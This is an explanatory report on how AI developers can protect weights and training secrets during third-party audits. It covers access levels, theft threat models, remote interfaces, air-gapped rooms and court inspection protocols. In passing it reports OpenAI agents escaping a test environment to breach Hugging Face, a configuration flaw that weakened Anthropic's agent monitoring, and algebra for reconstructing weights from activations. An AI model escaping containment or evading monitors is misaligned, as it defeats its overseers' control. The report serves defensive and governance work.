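# Protecting AI developers' models and training secrets during third-party audits

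## What auditors need to see and what could leak

In a third-party audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer, people independent of the company check whether its claims about the safety and security of its models are accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that auditors must also measure the developer's systems and practices against outside standards, and must use non-public information. This includes the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever has them can run it), unpublished training methods and internal records. Rival companies and foreign states want all of these, so sharing them with auditors creates a security problem.

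Brundage and colleagues propose broad audits that cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would also examine the company as a whole by reading governance records, checking how it divides its computing power and interviewing staff. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, with deeper access at the higher ones. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) describe a narrower review of whether a company keeps to its own safety framework, but they still list information-security risk among the drawbacks.

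A small group of organisations does this kind of work today. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, names several. METR measures how well models carry out substantial tasks on their own. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. Among government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements. Much of this work is model testing, which is narrower than an audit of a company, but these bodies can still be called auditors whenever they get non-public access, because the same secrets are at stake.

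### What the law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the only American law that requires developers of the largest models to hire an auditor. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must retain an independent third-party auditor every year. A developer counts as large if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. Failing to have the audit done can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

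Under the Act, the auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security protocols. It may restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove material, insist on review at its own premises and demand confidentiality. The only limit the audit provisions place on these restrictions is the auditor's right to the necessary materials, so the parties will have to work out in practice how strict they can be without obstructing the audit. These are compliance audits, which check whether the developer has a safety framework, follows it and has working internal controls. Much of the sensitive material will therefore be documents, and some of these audits may not involve the model weights at all.

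California has passed laws to regulate AI auditors but does not require developers to be audited. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, two September 2026 laws (SB 813 and AB 1405) create a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029 and a voluntary tier of state-approved verification organisations. Governor Gavin Newsom then sped up the timetable in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He also set a deadline of 16 November 2026 for recommendations on whether frontier developers should have to accept independent auditors on site, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. New York requires transparency reports and safety frameworks but no audit.

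The federal regime for frontier models is voluntary, under an executive order described in Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. DLA Piper (2026) noted in July that two members of Congress had released a discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", and that independent audits were under consideration there and elsewhere. In late November, audit duties for frontier companies were still only a proposal in Congress.

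The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to test them. To meet this requirement, signatories to the accompanying Code of Practice commit to giving independent external evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and versions without safety mitigations where appropriate. Nobody has settled what "sufficient" means. Hurel and colleagues point out that there is not yet a common framework for describing levels of auditor access, and that developers' policies range from fairly open to almost closed.

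Access can be narrow when its terms are left to negotiation, as it was in a recent case. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the only external investigation was by three researchers, who worked for six days at OpenAI's offices. These researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could strike any non-public information from their report.

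### Three depths of access

Auditors and developers usually classify access by how much of the model it exposes. With black-box access, the auditor can send queries and read the answers, and has only basic documentation. Grey-box access adds partial access to the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, perhaps some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer), or the ability to fine-tune it on new data. With white-box access, the auditor can see everything: the weights, the architecture, all activations, the training data and the development documents. Hurel and colleagues label these levels AL1, AL2 and AL3.

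How much an auditor needs to see depends on the claim. Suppose a developer states that its assistant does not lie to users, and that it verified this before release. The auditor can start by asking the assistant questions with known answers and reading the replies. Goyal and colleagues trained small detector programs to tell lies from honest replies, using four language models with public weights and transcripts in which each reply was labelled honest or a lie. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using only the text of the replies, the detectors scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model.

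Adding activations helped more than collecting extra transcripts. On average, 100 transcripts plus one layer of activations scored 0.92, slightly better than 3,000 transcripts without activations (0.90). With both 3,000 transcripts and activations, the score reached 0.98. Nearly all of the gain came from the layer closest to the output, though the score for Mistral, one of the four models, kept improving with deeper layers. A developer can therefore give an auditor most of the benefit without sharing the weights, by computing one layer's activations on its own machines and handing over only those numbers.

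In the same experiment, Goyal and colleagues tested the detectors on kinds of lies absent from their training, and the average score at full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Even an auditor who can see every activation could therefore miss a kind of deception the detectors weren't trained on.

An auditor cannot check the second half of the developer's statement, that it verified the model's honesty before release, by querying the model. The auditor needs the logs of the evaluation runs, proof that the version tested is the version released, and training records that show whether the test questions were in the training data. Training records can also reveal things that the model's behaviour does not. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a hidden objective in a model, while a team that could only query it did not.

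Other claims can be checked with far less access. When Goyal and colleagues estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups on average, extra queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the detector was reasonably large, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, since the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs. Deeper access matters more when the developer might cheat by returning an answer the model gave to a different input. Detectors that saw only the prediction did no better than chance at catching this, regardless of their size or number of queries, and they improved only as they saw more of the model's internals. Both results come from small artificial classifiers with five inputs, so the direction is more trustworthy than the figures. Still, they are evidence against using a single access level for all audits, and they give developers good reason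 to ask which claim each access request is meant to check.

### What there is to steal

An auditor may come across five kinds of asset, and they do not call for the same protection.

The model's weights are the most obvious secret that could leak. Auditors want the weights, or want computations run on them, so they can read activations and test what the model can do after fine-tuning has removed its safety training. Anyone who steals the weights has a working model the same day, without doing their own research.

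A training secret is unpublished know-how for building or improving models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, calls this an algorithmic insight and distinguishes three kinds: methods used before and during the main training run (such as an architecture or a way of cleaning data), methods applied afterwards, and methods that make a finished model run better or more cheaply. These secrets are valuable because they let developers get more out of the same hardware. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. A thief can use a stolen method to improve every model they train later, whereas a stolen weight file gives them only one model. To use the method, the thief needs computing power, data and engineers,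 or a buyer who has them.

Training data is a separate category. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count new methods of curating data as insights, but not raw datasets. An auditor may want samples of the data to check for hazardous material or leaked test questions. If those samples got out, they could help a competitor rebuild the model and help an attacker work out how to poison the next one.

Security documents describe how the developer protects everything else. Illinois will require large developers to publish an account of their cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights, with redactions where necessary. The auditor is entitled to the unredacted version, which shows the defences and their gaps. Evaluation results record which attacks on the model succeeded, what dangerous tasks it can do and how fast the developer is progressing. Auditors produce many of these results themselves,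 so they are on the auditor's computers from the start.

The categories overlap because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat protecting the weights as a precondition for protecting training secrets.

### Secrets that fit in a head

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties of a training secret, four of which affect how hard it is to guard. The first is size: a tuning trick may take three sentences to explain, while a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The second is the number of people who need access to do their jobs, since any of them could leak the secret. The third is the medium, since secrets held in source code, a slide deck, the weights or somebody's memory are vulnerable to different kinds of theft. The fourth is observability, the degree to which outsiders can infer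 the secret from the model's behaviour, speed or published scores. The other two properties affect how much a thief would want the secret. Transferability is how easily the method carries over to other models and hardware. Shelf life is how long the secret stays valuable before others discover or surpass it, which also bears on how long auditors should be bound to confidentiality.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between a secret's value and its size. For example, the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design underlying current language models, is compact enough that participants in their study thought it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

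A file is easier to guard than a memory because its owner knows where it is, can restrict who opens it, can log when it is copied, and can delete it. RAND's earlier study of weight security could therefore recommend, at only the second of its five levels, that weights stay on servers and never be copied to a laptop. There is no equivalent rule for what a person knows. The developer cannot make someone forget a secret or see when they pass it on, and they may not notice either if they leak it while helpfully answering a question at a conference.

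An auditor who has read a training recipe is one more person who could leak it. The developer does not employ or supervise the auditor, whose next client may be a competitor.

A hidden channel that carries 1,000 bits per second would take about 250 years to leak a model with one trillion weights stored at one byte each.

- Weights: 1,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 = 8 trillion bits. At 1,000 bits per second this takes 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years.
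- A training recipe of 5,000 characters, at one byte per character: 40,000 bits, which takes 40 seconds.

The rate is only illustrative, roughly that of a modem from the early 1980s. An ordinary gigabit network connection could transfer the weights in a little over two hours, and a person could read the recipe aloud in five or six minutes. The weights are 200 million times larger than the recipe, so they would take 200 million times as long to send over the same channel.

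A developer can protect weights by restricting every way data can leave, with no network connection, no storage devices and a daily cap on outgoing data. Even an imperfect cap helps, because it slows a theft enough to give somebody time to notice. None of this protects training secrets, which can be memorized or written in a page of notes or a paragraph of the audit report. To protect those, it is more useful to decide in advance whether the auditor has to see them at all, which members of the team will see them, what they may write down, and what they may do afterwards.

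The arithmetic also leaves out distillation, in which a thief trains a new model on the old one's answers without touching its weights. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models through automated querying. An auditor with generous query access could do the same, so even black-box access carries some risk.

### Attackers and security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts, half in person and half in their own time, judged which attack methods were feasible for which attackers. The researchers combined these judgments with follow-up interviews and a literature search to identify 44 attack vectors. Most come from RAND's earlier work on model weights. Six are new, and five of those involve people talking, watching or listening: former employees, coaxing in conversation, surveillance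 from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

One framework sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC) and matches each class to an insight security level (ISL), a set of measures that should stop most attacks by that class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker class | Typical resources for one operation | Examples of what the level adds |
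|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection; monitoring software on key devices |
| ISL2 | OC2: opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Need-to-know sharing; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Formal compartments; no personal devices for AI research |
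| ISL4 | OC4: routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Networks with no outside connection; shielded and soundproof rooms |
| ISL5 | OC5: the top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Government-style vetting; no remote work on the protected secrets |

The claim for ISL5 is weaker than for the other levels. One could plausibly claim that such a system would stop most top-priority operations. The whole scale relies on compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person sees only the part their task needs. Broad audits conflict with this principle because an auditor who has to judge the whole organisation may ask to look into several compartments at once, which few of the developer's own staff could do at the higher levels.

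The scale is based on the opinions of a small group of experts. They gave yes-or-no ratings, which the authors averaged and converted to a five-point scale. The experts broadly agreed that people are the main risk and that amateurs could carry out several attacks, including tricking staff and using exposed passwords. They disagreed about physical protection. Those from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielding against emanations (the signals that equipment gives off while it works) were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work thought them essential against states.

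Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote for developers securing their own premises, but an audit involves a second organisation. If a developer at ISL4 sends a training secret to an auditor at ISL2, the secret has only ISL2 protection, because a thief can steal it from the auditor. Either the auditor has to match the developer's security level, or the secret has to stay on the developer's premises.

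### RUSI's map of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues started from the auditor's access, rather than from the attacker as RAND did. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts from developers, audit organisations, government and civil society. Google supported the project and is also one of the developers whose models such auditors test. The study covers only closed models and excludes access by regulators and police.

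One taxonomy divides the risks into seven categories. In model theft, an attacker gets a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by distillation. In capability reconstruction, an attacker learns enough about the process to build something similar, so stolen training secrets belong in this category. Model manipulation is a lasting change to the model, such as a hidden backdoor, while a jailbreak or safety bypass gets round the model's safeguards without changing it. Accidental exposure happens without an attacker. The last two categories, credential compromise (stolen logins) and access persistence (access that outlasts the audit), make all the others worse. The taxonomy classes harmful use of the model, or "weaponisation", as an outcome rather than a category.

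Their matrix rates each kind of access against each risk. High means the access is a main route for the threat, medium means it helps substantially, and low means it contributes little. The ratings below omit the weaponisation column, and a dash marks an unrated combination.

| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Accident | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
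| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
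| Tools and surrounding software | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues judge the ability to change a model's internals to be the most dangerous kind of access overall, and queries and evaluation results the least dangerous. The ranking is different for confidentiality alone. Only read access to internals is rated high for theft, and only training data is rated high for reconstruction. The risk of accidental leaks is rated high for internals, training data and evaluation results, which an auditor might reasonably want to copy into a working folder.

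The paper presents its ratings as indicative and open to revision. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and companies disclose so few incidents that it is hard to tell which. The ratings also describe how far a type of access enables a threat, not how likely the threat is. A larger gap is that every row concerns access to a digital system or dataset, and none covers interviewing staff or reading internal memos. Yet Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both, and RAND's experts ranked human intelligence (recruiting, coaxing or planting people) as the most serious class of threat. A developer who used the matrix alone would probably underestimate the risk from what auditors remember.

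Hurel and colleagues give a real example of accidental exposure. In February 2023 Meta distributed LLaMA, a language model then under development, to external researchers it had vetted. The complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors combined with inadequate protection.

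This was a research release, not an audit, but an auditor might well request the same arrangement. Meta checked who received the model but kept no control over the copies. Because the recipients already had the complete file, one careless or disloyal person could leak it in the time an upload takes, rather than the 250 years calculated above. Meta had no way to recall the file afterwards. If the researchers had worked on Meta's own machines, that person would have had to get the weights out first.

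## Controlled rooms, networks and internet access

A developer can keep its files on its own machines and still let an auditor work with them. The loosest arrangement is a remote interface that runs the auditor's code on the model and sends back the results. A developer that wants more control can issue the auditor a monitored laptop, bring the auditor to its offices, or confine the work to an air-gapped room, where the computers have no connection to outside networks. The appropriate level of control depends on how much confidential material the audit will expose.

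### What each level of assurance exposes

Brundage and colleagues define their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion. Each level gives the auditor the access of the level below, plus more.

| Level | Length | Access to models and systems | Access to the organisation | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with next-word scores and reasoning traces; safety filters on or off | Organisation chart, written statements, a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 |
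| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, some training data, interviews across several teams | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; all training data; continuous monitoring | Any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year |
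| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; tests on hardware samples | Several independent teams with full access; unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers evidence directly, which can expose carelessness and cherry-picked test results, but still assumes that nobody at the company is deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, and an AAL-4 audit should catch deliberate deception by a determined and well-funded company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

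In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 already achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if the industry standardised its methods and invested in protocols for protecting intellectual property. Those protocols matter because an AAL-2 auditor spends months with training logs, data samples and the staff who made the decisions, and so is exposed to the developer's training secrets, whereas an AAL-1 auditor sees one system's answers and a few documents about it. Brundage and colleagues call this difficulty the transparency-security trade-off, a term from arms control. The information that would convince an outsider is often secret itself, or too mixed up with secrets to separate.

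Developers and outside researchers disagree about how much access auditors should get by default. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, and should first show that they can protect it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, plus anything else they ask for unless the developer states a specific reason to refuse. The Forum's rule would require auditors to justify each request. An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong will struggle to do that, so the rule fits narrow tests better than broad audits.

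### A remote interface

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that gives "de facto white-box" access. The auditor can run any process on the model, including reading activations and fine-tuning, but cannot copy the weights. An auditor could, for example, test the claim that an assistant does not lie by training a detector on 3,000 labelled transcripts and the activations of the layer closest to the output, as Goyal and colleagues did with public models.

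The auditor first has to write the code without seeing the model. Under one proposal that Casper and colleagues discuss, the developer supplies mock versions of the model and the data, which the auditor can inspect fully and use to build and debug the test. The auditor then submits the finished code and the transcripts. The developer's servers run the code on the real model and return either the activations or only the trained detector and its scores.

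The developer can log who submitted each job, what code it contained and what results it returned. Once the results reach the auditor's computer, the auditor can copy them freely, and the developer has no record of the copies.

The weights stay on the servers only if the interface limits what the code can return. A program that can read every number inside the model could write the weights into its results file. Limits that prevent this also rule out some legitimate analysis, and Casper and colleagues describe designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface as an open research problem. Simpler interfaces already exist. For example, OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without giving them the weights.

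Remote access also exposes login details to the internet. Charnock and colleagues point out that stolen credentials are one of the most common ways attackers get into an organisation, and that leaked keys can keep working for months. But remote access disrupts auditors' work less than the stricter arrangements do, because they can still use their own software and AI assistants and work with their colleagues.

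### How harmless outputs can add up to weights

Keeping the weights on the server does not guarantee that they stay secret. Casper and colleagues argue that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop someone reconstructing a model. A small subset of the weights would probably be little use to a thief, but other outputs, such as the products of weights and activations, may let someone work out the full set.

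The reason is simple algebra. A unit in a neural network multiplies each incoming activation by a weight and adds up the products. Take a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two unknown weights, w₁ and w₂, so that the sum is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. An auditor records the numbers while the model reads two different sentences:

- First sentence: the inputs are 1 and 2 and the sum is 8, so w₁ + 2w₂ = 8.
- Second sentence: the inputs are 3 and 1 and the sum is 9, so 3w₁ + w₂ = 9.

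Only w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3 satisfy both equations. Neither sentence gives the weights away by itself, but the two together do.

The same method works for a whole layer, with more unknowns. If W is the layer's matrix of weights, and the columns of X and Y hold its inputs and outputs for a series of examples, then Y = WX. Once there are as many independent examples as the layer has inputs, the auditor can calculate W = YX⁻¹. A layer with 8,000 inputs needs 8,000 examples. A language model produces one example for every word or word fragment it reads, so about twenty pages of text could be enough.

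In practice, rounding adds errors. Layers also contain steps other than plain multiplication, so the method works only where the auditor can see the numbers just before and just after a multiplication. The last step of a language model is one such place. The model multiplies the final activations, usually after rescaling them, by a matrix to get a raw score for every possible next word. An auditor might ask for those activations to train a lie detector and, weeks later, ask for the scores, which Brundage and colleagues include even at AAL-1. Each request is reasonable on its own, but an auditor with both the activations and the scores could work out the matrix.

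That is only one matrix of the model. The risk grows if the auditor can see more layers or can see gradients, which measure how the output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns, citing earlier research, that activations and gradients could help an evaluator recover internal parameters, embedding layers (which turn words into numbers) or even weights. It recommends either on-site evaluation or interfaces that keep the parameters on the developer's servers. Such an interface helps only if it also restricts which outputs the auditor can combine.

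An exit check that looks at each file separately will miss this kind of leak, so the developer needs a running record of every internal number it has released for a model, including releases to other auditors. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure in which the developer can object to a particular request and someone rules on the objection. This would make it harder for a developer to use the fear of reconstruction as an excuse to refuse every request.

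### A laptop from the developer

A monitored laptop lets the developer see what the auditor does with the results after they arrive. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version, in which the screen shows a desktop running on the developer's server. The paper is about a company's internal auditors, but the same controls would work for outsiders.

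In the lie-detection audit, the auditor opens the transcripts on this remote desktop, computes the activations and trains the detector there, so no file reaches the auditor's laptop. The developer switches off the shared clipboard, external drives and screen capture, and logs everything the auditor does apart from the passwords they type. The auditor has to ask the developer to release any result they want to take away. The auditor could still memorise what is on the screen, write it down or photograph it with a phone.

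The server blocks all outgoing traffic by default and allows connections only to a list of permitted destinations, such as the interface of the model under test. The developer has to choose these destinations carefully, because secrets can leave through them. A website that offers software downloads may also accept uploads, and typing a question into an online AI assistant sends the text to another company. Even the address in a web page request can contain a hidden message. It is safer to keep the list very short and have the developer's staff fetch anything else the auditor needs.

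Time and query limits restrict how much an auditor, or a thief with the auditor's password, can extract. According to Gomez and colleagues, when Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models for scheming, OpenAI let it see the models' hidden reasoning at a restricted rate and for a fixed period.

A developer can also cap how much data leaves each day. Suppose the cap is one gigabyte and the model again has a trillion one-byte weights. The activations and the single matrix below use two bytes per number.

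- Activations for the lie detector, with 8,000 numbers for each of 3,000 transcripts: 48 megabytes, or about 5% of one day's allowance.
- One matrix of 8,000 by 8,000 weights: 128 megabytes, or about 13% of one day's allowance.
- The whole model: 1,000 gigabytes, or 1,000 days.

The cap would hardly affect the audit and would make stealing the whole model take almost three years, but it would not protect an individual matrix.

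### Work at the developer's premises

Some questions are about the company more than the model, such as whether the developer tested its assistant's honesty before release. To answer these, Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents, usually at the developer's offices.

The auditor asks a company liaison for the test logs, reads them on a company computer, and asks the responsible engineer about anything unclear. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting each auditor's account to what the task requires, recording activity, and screening material before it leaves. They take several of these measures from other industries. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, for example, the bank must provide a lockable room with individual workstations, and the inspectors have read-only access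 to the relevant systems.

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking parts of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing one configuration setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made it much less likely that anyone would monitor it. METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic could have built a replica for remote testing, but an outsider would have had trouble confirming that it matched the live system, which changes all the time.

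METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the second embedded assessment, a six-day investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. The researchers could ask how OpenAI had put together the datasets and request a fuller set of transcripts. But even on site, they could not query the main model and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

Both visits were far shorter than the months that AAL-2 requires. Since then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Amodei has promised a continuing arrangement.

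Working on site avoids sending passwords and data over the internet, but the auditor also learns more by accident. They may overhear a conversation, see a screen unrelated to the audit, or hear a worry that an employee has not raised with management, and none of this is logged. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend seating evaluators away from unrelated work and supervising them. They argue that, with strong enough restrictions on later jobs, evaluators could in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. This is plausible for a narrow assessment but less convincing for a broad audit that spans the developer's compartments.

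### An air-gapped room

Gomez and colleagues recommend that auditors visit a secure facility at the developer's headquarters to access the most sensitive material, such as details of a newly found vulnerability or the encryption keys that protect the weights.

The developer first loads the documents, code or model onto the room's computers. The auditor gives any software they need to the developer's staff, who scan it and either carry it in or send it through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Brundage and colleagues propose using diodes to send a small, pre-agreed stream of information out of a data centre. This could confirm that the site is still running an audited model, without letting anyone send commands back in.

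The auditor then works on the room's computers, where the developer can log every file they open and every program they run. Air-gapping is much cheaper for reading documents and source code than for experiments on a frontier model. Reading needs only an ordinary computer, but running the model takes many specialised processors, so testing it offline means disconnecting a whole cluster.

Anything the auditor wants to take away goes through an exit check. Charnock and colleagues point to trusted research environments for sensitive health and statistical data, where staff screen researchers' results before release. In an AI audit, the auditor would submit a file and explain what it is for. A reviewer would compare it with the agreed scope, query anything sensitive, and keep a copy of what they released. A table of the lie detector's scores should pass easily. The detector itself is harder to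 judge because it consists of numbers derived from the model's activations. The reviewer would need to check the raw activations against the record of earlier releases.

A dishonest auditor could still hide data in the last digits of a results table, so short files with rounded numbers are safer. Exit checks also have a drawback for honest auditors, because if the reviewer works for the developer, the company sees their findings before they leave the building.

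### Source-code rooms in patent cases

American courts have long experience with a similar problem. In a patent case, one company's experts may need to read a rival's source code. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents* is a template that parties can adapt, and it includes optional terms for this situation:

- The owner provides the code in searchable form on a secured computer, in a secured room, with no internet or network access. The room is normally at the office of the owner's lawyers.
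- The reviewers may not copy any of the code onto a storage device.
- The owner may watch the reviewers, but only to make sure that they do not record, copy or transmit the code without permission.
- The reviewers may ask for paper copies of limited portions for court filings, expert reports or testimony, but not simply to read the code on paper. They must lock the copies away and may not scan them.
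- The reviewers' side keeps a record of everyone who has inspected the code.

The owner also has 14 days to object to a named expert. If the dispute reaches the judge, the owner must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need.

Judges adjust these terms to the case. eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* summarises a 2013 dispute in which the court required EPL's reviewers to read the code and take notes on an encrypted computer supplied by Apple. The court banned mobile phones, and Apple promised to provide a landline. EPL could not make electronic copies and had to justify any request for paper copies that Apple challenged. In a case against Nokia, the *Order re Joint Motion for Entry of Supplemental Protective Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California required the code to be kept on two stand-alone computers that were not connected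 to any network, even a local one.

### The inspection of OpenAI's training data

Courts have since applied the same approach to AI developers. Authors including Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay sued OpenAI for using their books to train its models. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal magistrate judge in California adopted an inspection protocol agreed by both sides. The plaintiffs' representatives could examine the training data in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, on a computer without internet or other network access. According to Futurism, this was the first time OpenAI had let outsiders see its training data.

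TechStory adds that everyone involved had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and nobody could bring a phone, computer or camera. The inspectors could take notes on a computer in the room but could not copy training data into them. At the end of each day, they transferred their notes to another device while OpenAI's representatives supervised, so the company under inspection was effectively checking what left the room.

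A court let The New York Times examine ChatGPT's source code, but only in a secure room with no internet connection, according to *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) by the law firm Debevoise. Debevoise also describes a later order that required an AI developer to produce its training data. There the court told the parties to file an updated security protocol under seal, so that the dataset would be adequately protected against cyber breaches.

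These cases are good evidence that outsiders can examine code and data offline, even when the two sides are opposed. They are weaker evidence for audits that involve experiments, because the inspectors came to read and search, not to run tests on a frontier model. Litigants also have a judge who can rule on disputes about access. For audits, Brundage and colleagues propose clear escalation procedures and independent mediation to keep such disputes from delaying or obstructing the work.

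### Working offline and under observation

Auditors in a sealed room lose access to their usual software, computing power, colleagues and AI assistants. This can damage the audit in ways nobody foresees when agreeing to the terms. Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents*, a guide for lawyers and expert witnesses, warns that lawyers often accept restrictions on source-code review without understanding how these affect the expert's ability to use a sound method.

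The OpenAI investigation shows how much auditors now depend on AI. The incident was so large that the researchers had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, though Charnock and colleagues report that the agents were often unreliable. Without AI, three people could have examined only a fraction of the material in six days.

Some of these losses are fairly easy to reduce. The auditor can prepare and test their tools on a mock model before entering the room. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should have enough computing power, good software for searching logs, and technical support from the developer. An AI model installed on the room's machines could replace an online assistant, although an auditor would have reason to distrust one the developer chose. Colleagues outside can still help with questions that reveal no secrets, and the landline in the Apple case served a similar purpose.

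Auditors and courts have tried several of the measures in this section, including supplied computers, offline rooms, rate limits and short on-site visits. Mock models and data diodes have been proposed, but this literature contains no reports of their use in a frontier audit.

A developer that observes an audit can learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that prevent the developer from watching or influencing the tests. This conflicts with the advice to log everything the auditor does, because a complete log on the developer's server contains the questions. In food safety, medical devices and car emissions, regulators avoid the conflict by running test facilities themselves. Secure enclaves could hide the tests from the machine's owner, but as of January 2026 the trials that Brundage and colleagues describe had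 used only small models outside production.

The patent template's rule that the owner may watch only to prevent copying suggests a more modest solution. The developer could give the logs to security staff who have no part in training models, and let them read the content only when an alarm or an exit check gives them a reason. The auditor would still have to trust the developer to keep those staff separate from the people who build the model.

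If the restrictions make a proper test impossible, Gomez and colleagues recommend that the auditor offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues go further, arguing that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already may. A developer that restricts access too much would then risk a worse report.

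## Rules for devices, notes and recordings

An air-gapped room keeps files off the internet, but an auditor with a phone can still photograph the screen and send the picture after leaving. Developers therefore need rules about what people carry in, write down and take away. The US government has detailed public rules for its SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), the rooms where officials handle closely guarded intelligence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adopt the full SCIF standard only at ISL5, but they include many of its device measures at lower levels.

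### What each device adds

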